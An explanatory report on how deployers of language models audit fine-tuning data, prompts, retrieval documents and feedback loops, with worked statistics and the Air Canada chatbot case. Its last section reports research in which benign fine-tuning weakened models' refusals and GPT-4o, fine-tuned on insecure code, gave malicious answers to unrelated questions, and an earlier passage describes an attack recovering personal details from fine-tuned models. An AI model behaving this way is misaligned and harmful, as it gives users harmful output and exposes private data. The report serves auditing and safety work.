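# Auditing datasets, prompts and feedback loops in organisations that deploy language models

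## What does a deployer control, and what counts as an audit of it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it receives. Most organisations that use one did not build it. Banks, airlines and hospitals typically rent a model from a company such as Anthropic or Google and build a product around it, such as a customer-service chatbot or an assistant that drafts insurance paperwork. The company that trains and supplies the model is the model provider, and the organisation that puts it to use is the deployer. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT on its own models.

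A deployer has little control over how the provider built the model, but it usually controls three things that shape the product's behaviour: the data for any further training, the written instructions that accompany every conversation, and how it uses feedback from users. Auditing them means checking them systematically against stated criteria and documenting the check so that someone else can review the evidence.

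### One request, from question to reaction

Suppose a customer asks a retailer's chatbot whether she can return headphones after opening the box. The retailer's software first adds a system prompt before her question. This is a set of standing instructions, normally hidden from users, on matters such as tone, forbidden topics and company rules. The software may also search the retailer's own documents for passages about returns and add them, along with earlier turns of the conversation and anything the product has stored about her. All of this goes to the model, usually on the provider's servers, which generates an answer. Filters may then block or alter the answer before the customer reads it. She may click a thumbs-down, rephrase the question, phone a human or leave, and the retailer can log each of these reactions.

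The provider controls the model, its training data, the version that runs on its servers and some of the filters. It also decides how much authority the deployer's instructions carry. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that puts OpenAI's own rules first, the developer's instructions second (the developer here is the deployer) and the user's third, though developers and users can override many of the defaults. The retailer controls the system prompt, the document collection, the stored customer information, its own filters and how it handles reactions.

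Neumann and Singh point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party generally sees only the parts of a system it manages. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate classifier labels the case a mental health crisis, and the model writes a crisis response. The passing complaint ends up as a formal report, even though every component may have worked as its maker intended. Tests of the model alone would miss the problem, and tests of the finished product would detect the bad result but not its source, which is a good reason to audit the parts as well as the whole.

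How much deployers do with each part is less well documented. The best figures are in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners. It covers agents, which are products in which a model carries out a task in several steps. Fourteen of the 20 teams used a model without further training, and 17 used closed models, whose inner workings the provider does not disclose. Among the surveyed systems, 34% had prompts written entirely by hand, and another 45% had prompts that people drafted with a model's help. Just over half of the systems used prompts of fewer than 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while a few used prompts of more than 10,000. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected outputs.

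These figures date from April to November 2025 and over-represent the researchers' own professional networks, so they are a poor guide to exact proportions today. They still suggest that most deployers control the model's behaviour mainly through the prompt, and that many change the prompt without a standing test to measure the effect.

### Training, prompting and feedback

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that determines which text it produces. In pre-training, the provider has the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. After billions or trillions of these predictions, the model can continue almost any kind of text, but it has no consistent way of responding to a customer.

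Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, perhaps a few thousand sample answers to questions about returns. It changes the weights again, so it can affect answers on subjects the new examples don't cover. Reinforcement learning, a related method, uses a score called a reward signal to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. The score is often based on preference data, which record the responses people rated well or chose over others. Providers do much of this work before release. A deployer can do more, either through a provider's fine-tuning service or on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

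Prompting does not change a model's weights. A system prompt is text that the model processes before it answers, and if an engineer deletes a line, the next request goes out without it. This makes prompts easy to correct, but it also lets one person change a product's behaviour for every user in a few seconds.

User feedback, such as a thumbs-down, affects a deployed model's later behaviour only if a person or an automated process acts on it, because the model's weights normally stay fixed until someone trains it again. An engineer might rewrite the prompt after a run of complaints. A team might pick the best-rated conversations as fine-tuning examples, or turn the ratings into a reward signal. Each of these paths is a feedback loop, and they can run through different departments, so an auditor may have to map them before checking any.

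### What makes a check an audit

Published definitions of auditing agree on the need for evidence and criteria but differ on how independent the auditor must be. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, define auditing as a "systematic and independent process" of gathering and weighing evidence about an entity and reporting the result to those concerned. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define auditing in general as a "qualified party" examining an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, accepts that an internal audit can have value if the unit conducting it has enough power and independence, but prefers to call a product team's check of its own work "evaluation" or "assurance".

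Independence matters because teams are lenient with themselves. But it comes in degrees, and a deployer's own staff are often the only people with access to its prompts and data. A workable minimum is that someone set the criteria before the check began, and that a person who took no part in the check could review the evidence and reach a different conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean any activity that measures or characterises a system. If the retailer asks its chatbot 500 questions about returns and finds 20 wrong answers, it has evaluated the chatbot and measured an error rate of 4%. That figure becomes audit evidence if the retailer had already set a limit, say 2%, and has kept the questions, the answers and its reasons for marking each of the 20 wrong. Verification is narrower because it settles whether a particular claim is true, for example that no customer's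 name remains in the fine-tuning data.

Monitoring differs from auditing mainly in timing, since it runs continuously while the system operates and auditing mostly examines past activity. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) defines the relation between the two exactly. It treats a rule as a function *f* that takes the history of inputs and outputs so far and returns a verdict of satisfied, violated or still open. A monitor computes *f* as events arrive, while a log auditor takes a stored record of steps p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and computes the whole series f(p₁), f(p₁, p₂), …, f(p₁, …, pₙ).

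One of their sample rules forbids shipping a product until the customer's payment is confirmed. If a log shows an order, then a shipment, then a payment, the monitor returns "open" after the order and "violated" after each of the other two events. The late payment does not undo the violation, and the sequence of verdicts shows the step at which it happened. An auditor can therefore run any monitor on a stored log, provided the deployer kept one, but a log of outputs does not show who approved the prompt. Auditing and monitoring also overlap in subject matter. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) sorts the targets of audits by six categories that NIST, the US standards agency, drew up for monitoring after deployment.

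In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) repeats a lesson from the red-teaming of 100 generative AI products, that the practice "differs fundamentally from benchmarking". A benchmark puts the same questions to every version of a system, so their scores can be compared. A red team adapts its approach to what works, so its success proves that a failure is possible but is little evidence of how often ordinary customers will encounter it. An auditor can use benchmarks to compare versions and red-teaming to find possible failures.

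### Where a deployer's audit falls

Mökander and colleagues divide the auditing of language models into three layers. Governance audits examine the provider's organisational procedures, lines of accountability and quality management. Model audits test the model for qualities such as robustness and truthfulness after pre-training and before anyone adapts it to a product. Application audits examine the products that others build on the model.

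An application audit has two parts. In the first, auditors assess the product's function by checking whether its purpose is lawful and ethical, and whether it fits the uses the provider intended and the limits the model audit found. In the second, they study the product's effects on users and others, whatever its purpose, before launch and continuously afterwards. Application auditors usually need only black-box access, which means sending inputs and observing outputs.

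A deployer's audit belongs mainly to the application layer, but some of its questions fall outside that layer. Who may edit a live prompt, for example, is a governance question about the deployer. Mökander and colleagues considered extending governance audits to downstream companies but set the idea aside, because so many scattered organisations build on these models that such audits would be hard to carry out. A single company can still examine its own procedures, since the difficulty is in imposing audits on everyone. Fine-tuning also takes the audit beyond the application layer, because a deployer that changes the weights has partly made a new model and can no longer rely entirely on the provider's tests of the old one.

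Such an audit also has limits. Brundage and colleagues confine their proposals to the companies that develop the most capable systems, and argue that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. This seems right for claims about the product's overall safety, but it matters less for narrower findings. A retailer, for example, can establish what its own prompt contains regardless of the state of the provider's records.

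### The Air Canada ruling

A deployer can be held responsible for sentences that none of its staff wrote. Air Canada argued something close to the opposite and lost. Alamdari and colleagues call the case a "cautionary tale" for companies adopting the technology.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns misleading information from the chatbot on Air Canada's website. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died. According to the reply, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at the normal price, applied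 for the refund within the week and did not get it. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

The airline argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it, whether on a static page or in a chat window.

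Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. As a third defence, Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff, but it did not put them in evidence. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Rivers ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

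The Air Canada chatbot's reply may well have been a script written by an employee rather than the output of a language model. The airline did not tell the Civil Resolution Tribunal what kind of chatbot it ran, and the conversation took place some weeks before ChatGPT's release. Rivers's reasoning applies whatever the technology, but it places a heavier burden on a deployer whose chatbot composes a new answer each time, because staff cannot proofread those answers in advance as they could a script. Reasonable care with a language model has to mean something else, such as asking it likely questions and comparing its answers with the company's policy. The decision records no evidence that anyone at Air Canada had done this.

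### The questions an auditor asks

The same four questions apply to each of the three things a deployer controls.

| | Fine-tuning data | System prompt | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is there?** | Which examples, from which sources, with what errors or personal details? | Which instructions, in which version, in which product? | Which reactions does the product collect, and where do they go? |
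| **Who approved it?** | Who accepted the dataset for training, and by what criteria? | Who can edit the live text, and who has to agree first? | Who decided which reactions count as success? |
| **What does it do to behaviour?** | How do answers differ before and after fine-tuning? | What happens to the answers when one line goes? | Do well-rated answers become more accurate, or only more pleasing? |
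| **What changed?** | Which examples has the team added or dropped? | Which lines differ from the last approved version? | Has the mix of users shifted, or the weight their reactions carry? |

An auditor can answer the first question by reading the files, and the second from approval records, where they exist. The third requires running the product, usually twice, with and without the item being tested. The fourth has to be answered repeatedly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks", and they recommend that every finding state its assumptions and lapse when one of them fails. For a deployer, one such assumption is that the provider's model has not changed. Pan and colleagues found teams running old models alongside new ones because an upgrade could break a product whose prompts and tests had been developed around the old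 model's behaviour.

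## How is a fine-tuning dataset checked?

A fine-tuning dataset is usually a file of examples, each pairing an input with the answer the model should learn to give. The retailer's file might hold 50,000 customer questions with replies. Staff wrote some of these examples, and the rest came from old support chats, a download site or another language model. Training makes the model more likely to give replies like the ones in the file, including the wrong ones. Auditors generally check where the records came from before checking their contents, because records the company has no right to use don't need proofreading.

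The most thorough recent audit is Larson and Leach's *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which examined 400,000 scanned documents that became public through litigation against American tobacco companies. Researchers have used these documents since 2015 to train and test programs that sort documents into 16 types, such as letters, invoices and resumes. The best reported accuracy is 98.8%, yet Larson and Leach found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. A deployer's chat data will have different faults in different proportions, but most of the audit's methods still apply.

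### Source, licence and consent

An inventory lists every part of the dataset with its source, date, number of records and producer. To test it, an auditor traces some records back to their origin and compares the listed counts with the file. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), an audit of machine-generated speech data, keeps the training records separate from 113 recordings that the builders had selected for quality review, and never uses a count from one group as the denominator for the other. A retailer that measures errors only in chats that customers escalated would break this rule. It is safest to leave a record out until someone can name its source.

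For downloaded data, the auditor also needs the licence. ScanCode, a free tool, compares a project's files with an index of more than 32,000 licence texts and variants. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, used it on 1,015 datasets from Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models. All were labelled with permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse as long as the licence text and copyright notice stay with the material. 96.5% of the datasets lacked the licence text, so it is unclear whether the permission holds.

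Scanning a dataset's own files won't reveal what its makers copied from elsewhere. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, and 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. When no licence is declared, the owner keeps all rights by default. Share-alike terms, which require anyone who builds on the material to pass on the same terms, were still attached at the application in only 4.7% of the chains that began with them. The study covers popular models whose training data is declared, as it is for only about 7% of models on Hugging Face, so the results for other models may be better or worse.

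If a source's licence is missing or conflicting, the company has to ask the owner, find a substitute or drop the source. How the company obtained the file also matters. In a case against Anthropic, a US court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

Consent also has to be checked, because the retailer may own its chat logs but have told customers only that it would use them to answer their questions. A scanner cannot settle this, so someone has to find the notice that customers saw at the time and compare it with the new purpose, for which data-protection law may require a fresh legal basis. *TEDI* (2025), a set of questions for assessing dataset documentation, covers whether the licences of individual records permit AI training and whether the collectors took only the data they needed. If the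 answer to either question is no, the retailer has to remove the records, however good they are.

### Personal data

A fine-tuned model can leak details from its training file. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, put invented personal details into small medical and legal datasets, fine-tuned models on them, and tried to recover the details belonging to a named person. Knowing even a little about that person's circumstances could make the attack substantially more successful. The attack requires the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which many chat products do not expose, so a determined insider or business customer is more likely to be able to carry it out than an ordinary user.

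The usual check is to run a detector that searches the dataset for personal details. Its recall is the share of the personal details in the data that it finds, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Larson and Leach tested four detectors on 1,773 documents that people had already marked up. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, found 97% of the documents containing a US Social Security number, Google's detector 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. The audit recorded eleven types of sensitive detail, including seven that none of the four could detect.

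How well a detector works depends heavily on the kind of personal detail it is looking for. In *REDACT* (2026), Vats, Agrawal and colleagues tested detectors on synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive details, such as health, religion and criminal offences, while two language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 74% and 77%. But in *Mind the Gap* (2026), a language model missed 22.3% of people's names in unfamiliar text, while Presidio found every Social Security number and internet address. The rate of false alarms also varies. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), only about a quarter of Presidio's alarms were correct, because it mistook mathematical notation for identifiers.

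A sensible audit uses both a pattern-based tool and a language model, and has people check the records they flag. People also read some records that neither tool flagged, because otherwise they wouldn't know what the tools missed.

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, applied much of this to a dataset too large to read. DataComp CommonPool contains 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. The researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of it, ran Presidio on the captions and on text inside the images, and inspected the flagged items by hand before counting any. They estimated that the full dataset contains at least 136,000 images of resumes. The curators had supplied a tool that blurs faces, but it missed an estimated 100 million or more. Its face detector had found about 90.5% of faces in the curators' own tests, but missing the other 9.5% leaves many faces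 unblurred across billions of images. The estimates are minimums because the researchers could not count what their own tools missed.

When an auditor finds personal data, the team can delete the record or replace the detail. Larson and Leach replaced nearly all the details they found, on 15,956 pages (4.0% of the dataset), with plausible invented values of the same type. They then ran a document classifier on 445 resumes before and after, and none of its predictions changed. Replacement also protects details that the search missed, because a reader can't assume that a Social Security number on the page is real. Replacement doesn't fix a model already trained on the original file, which needs to be retrained from an earlier version or at least tested for leaks.

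### Duplicates

A program can easily find exact copies by computing a short fingerprint, or hash, of each record and looking for repeats. A common measure for near-copies is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. "Can I return opened headphones within 30 days" and the same question with "14" in place of "30" share seven words out of nine, for a similarity of 0.78. *TuneAhead* (2026), a paper on predicting fine-tuning results, gives 0.9 as an example threshold for a duplicate. A set of 50,000 records contains about 1.25 billion pairs, so programs use a shortcut called MinHash that estimates the similarity without comparing every pair.

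Word overlap misses questions that mean the same thing in different words, and it can match texts that disagree. For example, two replies that each contain 100 distinct words and differ only in the number of days allowed have a similarity of 0.98. A program that automatically deletes one of them may keep the obsolete policy, so a person should read such pairs.

Duplicates matter partly because they make a model more likely to reproduce its training text. *Merlin* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that memorisation rises with the number of copies, and that near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much as exact ones. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) used a classifier to rate how likely records in a programming dataset were to be memorised. Removing the 10% rated most likely cut the memorisation rate from 3.71% to 1.86%, while removing a random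 10% barely changed it.

Some repetition is legitimate, however. If a third of customers ask about delivery times, a dataset with only one such question no longer resembles the work the product will do. Deleting copies of a bulk template is usually right, but someone should record any decision to reduce how often a common question appears.

### Overlap with test sets

If test questions also appear in the training file, a good score may show only that the model has memorised the answers. In the tobacco documents, 35.2% of test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, often the same form with different entries. Larson and Leach found these by using a quick similarity search to pick the ten closest training pages for each test page, then comparing the images and text of each pair in detail. On 1,472 pairs that they had judged by hand, the method reported no false matches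 but found only 82.9% of the real ones, so the true overlap is probably higher than 35.2%.

For ordinary text, the standard check looks for runs of words that appear in both the fine-tuning data and the test questions. *Rufus-Air* (2026) searched its open model's fine-tuning data for eight-word phrases from test questions and found 26 contaminated pairs, then confirmed another 42 by reading further candidates by hand. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a similar eight-word scan and acknowledges that the scan will not find paraphrased or translated questions.

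Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, collected pairs of training and test items that pose essentially the same problem in different words, then ran published screening methods on them. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. They also fine-tuned models on data in which about 4 items in 10,000 were such paraphrases, which they estimate is the natural rate. Scores on other questions from the same test rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. A team could easily mistake such gains for a real improvement, but in related experiments they mostly did not carry over to similar tests. The effect varied between tests.

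*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more elaborate search that looks for verbatim copies and passages with similar meaning, then has a language model judge each likely match. The 20,671 training samples it removed were only about 0.09% of the total, but they matched 6.0% of the test questions.

Not every match is a problem. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a Brazilian model, examines all 73 overlaps its search found. Standard legal wording accounted for 26, and 23 came from old exams that websites had republished. Five were coincidences involving well-known cultural or literary texts, and 19 were real overlaps with test datasets. After confirming a leak, a team can delete the training record or replace the test question. The retailer can prevent much of this leakage by splitting its data by conversation and template before training, so that versions of the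 same exchange never end up in both the training and test sets.

### Wrong labels, and reviewers who disagree

The label in a sorting task is a category, but in a chat dataset it is in effect the reply itself, so the auditor asks whether the company wants its product to imitate that reply. Reviewers need written criteria for both kinds of dataset, and the tobacco dataset had none. Larson and Leach wrote definitions for all 16 categories. Seven student volunteers then spent about two years checking every page, marking each label "yes", "no" or "unsure". The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers. Error rates ranged from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters, many of which were really memos.

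Software can look for label errors faster. Confident learning, a common method, trains a model on the data and flags records whose labels disagree with the model's predictions. This works when errors are rare and scattered but fails when they are consistent, because the model learns them. Most of the placeholder pages in the tobacco dataset, which read "image not available", are labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one classified all 54 placeholder pages in the test set as advertisements. If most of the retailer's old chats give last year's returns policy, the same method could flag the correct replies as errors.

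Serious faults also occur in fine-tuning datasets. For *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol score the 100,000 answers in HealthCareMagic-100k, a medical dataset, for risk to patients. Only 27.68% received one of the two safest scores. That figure is a model's judgement and depends on its instructions, but it alarmed the team enough that they had the model rewrite 45,000 answers and clinicians review 25,000 of them.

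Preference data can also mislead because the preferred response may only be the better of two bad ones. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) hand-labelled about 4,200 responses from a dataset Anthropic had published. Paid raters had chosen each response as the more harmless of two. The researchers found 11.8% acceptable, 43.7% harmful, and 44.5% harmless only because the model had failed to answer properly.

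Since all of these checks rely on judgement, an audit should measure whether reviewers agree. Simple percentages can flatter them. Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 replies:

| | Reviewer B: acceptable | Reviewer B: faulty |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Reviewer A: acceptable** | 88 | 5 |
| **Reviewer A: faulty** | 5 | 2 |

They agree on 90 replies. But each accepts 93% of replies, so two people who accepted 93% at random would agree 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

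κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.23

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here it is low because each reviewer found seven faulty replies and only two were the same. In *REDACT*, reviewers who assigned sensitivity levels to personal details agreed 90.5% of the time, but kappa was just 0.25. When Shi and colleagues compared a language model's safety judgements of fine-tuned models' answers with those of clinicians, raw agreement was slightly lower, at 88.8%, but kappa was 0.73. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 87% agreement in the first case and 59% in the second.

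A low kappa often points to vague instructions, which reviewers can fix by discussing the disputed records, rewriting the criteria and labelling again. A high kappa does not prove that the labels are right, because two reviewers can share a misunderstanding. An audit should report the agreement table along with kappa, because kappa can drop sharply when faults are rare.

### Missing people and cases

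A dataset can be accurate and still omit some of the people the product will serve. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "quality of service" harm for systems that work less well for certain social groups. To check for gaps, the retailer could list the languages, customer groups and kinds of request in its recent support traffic, then count the training records for each. Rare but serious cases, such as a customer reporting a battery fire, belong on the list even if the traffic contains none.

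Checking a dataset requires looking at the context in which terms appear as well as counting them. Chehbouni and colleagues searched for 50 identity terms in the Anthropic dataset, which has one part about helpfulness and another built from attempts to provoke harmful answers. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the part about harm, while "old" and "American" appeared more often in the part about helpfulness. When the researchers trained small, older models on the data, the models refused harmless requests at different rates for different demographic groups.

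Word searches also miss people who never mention their group, so an auditor should test the fine-tuned model on material from outside the dataset. When Larson and Leach did this with documents from other sources, programs that relied on page images lost up to 28 percentage points of accuracy, while those that relied on text lost 3 or 4. When the retailer finds a gap, it can collect more examples, or send those cases to a human until it has them.

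### Machine-generated text

Many teams use one language model to write training examples for another. Reviewers can't reliably identify these examples by style, so the inventory should list the model, prompt and source material used to produce each one. Reviewers can then compare the generated text with its source.

That comparison is important because mistakes are easy to miss in fluent text. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025), a language model rewrote training examples, and the researchers read 30 of the 54,888 results. Of those 30, 93.3% had clear questions, but only 60.0% had answers that were consistent and faithful to the source, and 46.7% met all five of the researchers' criteria. *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (2025) reports better results from a larger check. Of 500 randomly chosen records,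 455 were correct, 43 contained factual errors or invented content, and two had formatting faults.

The sizes of these samples matter as much as the percentages. With 14 good records out of 30, the 95% confidence interval for the share of good records in the whole dataset is about 30% to 64%, and the researchers warn against treating the result as precise. It still justifies stopping to investigate. With 45 faulty records out of 500, the interval for the fault rate is about 7% to 12%, which is precise enough to reject the file if the limit was, say, 5%.

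### How many records should someone read?

If a fraction *p* of the records in a file are faulty, the chance that a reviewer finds no fault in *n* randomly chosen records is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the fault rate of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean records the bound is 1%, so a file of 50,000 could still contain 500 bad records.

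The same formula gives the number of records to read to find a problem of a given size. If 250 of 50,000 records are bad, *p* is 0.5%, and a reviewer needs to read about 600 records for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one. This number hardly depends on the size of the file, so about 600 would also be right for five million records with the same fault rate.

Both calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every fault. If the reviewer notices only 80% of them, the bound after 300 clean records rises from 1% to 1.25%. Larson and Leach sampled 16,000 of their training pages before checking all of them. The sample suggested that 9.8% had a wrong or ambiguous label, while the full review found 10.45%. They suspect that some errors only become apparent after a reviewer has seen many similar documents. Even reading every record will not catch data that look clean but still harm the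 model's behaviour.

Random samples of the whole file are also inefficient when faults cluster. Suppose 1,000 of the retailer's 50,000 records concern disputed refunds, and 200 of those are wrong. The errors make up 0.4% of the file, so a random sample of 300 records has a 30% chance of missing them all. A random sample of just 20 refund disputes has about a 1% chance of missing them all.

This is the reasoning behind stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the file into groups, or strata, and samples each one. Source, topic, language and date are natural ways to group the records. To estimate the fault rate for the whole file, the auditor multiplies each group's rate by its share of the records and adds the results. When the rates differ as much as they did in the tobacco documents (1.5% and 31.3%), the separate figures are often more useful than the total because they show where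 to spend the repair budget.

Risk-based sampling picks the records most likely to be faulty or harmful, such as those flagged by a detector or involving medical advice. It finds more faults per hour, but the fault rate among suspicious records can't be used to estimate the rate in the rest. A practical audit uses a stratified random sample to estimate the overall rate and a risk-based sample to find faults. For *XDomainBench* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning, six doctoral students read half of the dataset by hand. They found problems in 0.4% of the records and used the patterns they saw to search the other half.

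### Documents the model looks up

Many deployers never fine-tune a model but give it documents to search, a method known as retrieval. These documents affect answers as soon as someone adds them, without a training run that would give a reviewer the chance to step in. They need most of the same checks as a fine-tuning dataset, and three other properties deserve particular attention.

The auditor should first check each document's age, because an old returns policy can be clearly written but wrong. Each document should have an effective date, an expiry or review date and an owner. A script can list overdue documents, but it can't detect that an owner renewed a date without reading the page. The search index often holds a separate copy of the documents, so the auditor should also change or delete a test document and check whether the chatbot still quotes the old text.

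Authority means knowing which document to follow when two conflict. A draft, a blog post and the official policy may all match a customer's question equally well. Air Canada's dispute arose because its chatbot contradicted the policy page it linked to, and a retriever that draws on contradictory pages can cause the same problem. An auditor can search for the most important questions, such as those about refund deadlines, and check all the passages returned for each one for contradictions. The owner then withdraws the less authoritative document or marks it so that the search ranks it lower.

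Access rights matter most in products for employees. If the system copies files into an index without their permissions, a junior employee might obtain a salary list by asking a casual question. To test this, the auditor signs in to accounts with different permissions, asks for restricted facts, and checks both the passages the search retrieved and the chatbot's answers. A refusal doesn't show that access is restricted, because the model may have received the restricted fact and could disclose it to someone who phrases the question differently. The fix is to filter documents by the user's permissions before the model receives them.

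### Datasheets

The results of these checks need to be recorded, and the best-known format is the datasheet for datasets. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in a 2021 paper, by analogy with the documents that accompany electronic components. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a datasheet covers a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists some of the questions in a datasheet, including who paid for the dataset, whether it is a sample of a larger set, and whether information about people came from them directly or from third parties.

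Studies have found that dataset documentation is patchy. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined 100 popular datasets on four sites and found that instructions for using the data were the most common kind of information. *CroissantMiner* (2026) looked for 30 items of information in 602 papers about datasets and found an average of 19.2 per paper. More than 99% of the papers gave a name, a description and the creators, but fewer than a quarter gave the period of collection or explained what was missing, which an auditor needs to know to judge the data's age and coverage. The gaps may be partly because such documents lack a clear purpose or organisational incentives, as earlier research cited in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) found.

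Even a complete datasheet only describes a dataset. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) criticises conference documentation rules because they do not require anyone to measure a dataset's quality. For example, CommonPool's curators warned in its datasheet that it was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data, but Hong and colleagues had to audit the files to estimate how much. The curators also said they intended the dataset for academic research and did not condone its use in deployed models, but they released it under a licence that allows commercial use. A deployer that recorded only the licence would have missed the warning and the intended limit on use.

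## Can data that pass inspection still make a model behave badly?

Fine-tuning can affect a model's answers on any subject. Training on a file about returns may change how the model responds to a request for malware or a question about grief, and a reviewer can't see that effect by reading the file. Researchers have found several ways this happens, some of which should worry an ordinary deployer more than others. Deployers that only write prompts don't face the problem directly.

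### Harmless data that weaken refusals

Providers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether this training survives fine-tuning on harmless data. They took Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, and trained two models of the time on them, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Before and after, they sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from OpenAI's and Meta's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. These are the shares that received a 5:

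| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Searches for personal data, duplicates or wrong labels would have missed this, because the damage did not require faulty records. It depended partly on the training settings. Larger learning rates, which move the weights further at each step, generally made it worse, so a file that did no harm in one training run may cause harm in another.

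GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are now very old, but newer models have the same problem. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on school maths problems, though the loss was smaller than after training on harmful material. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that this happens because the model refuses less often, even though its internal activity still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A deployer might also fine-tune a chatbot specifically to stop it refusing innocent questions, and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) investigates when this makes it less likely to refuse harmful ones too.

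How much this matters depends on who uses the product and what filters it has. A shopping assistant probably gets few requests for malware. Qi and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which the makers of a chatbot for high-school students assume that the original model's safety training is still intact.

### Narrow faults with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's makers intend. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions Betley's team had selected after seeing results, but only 6% were on 48 questions chosen in advance.

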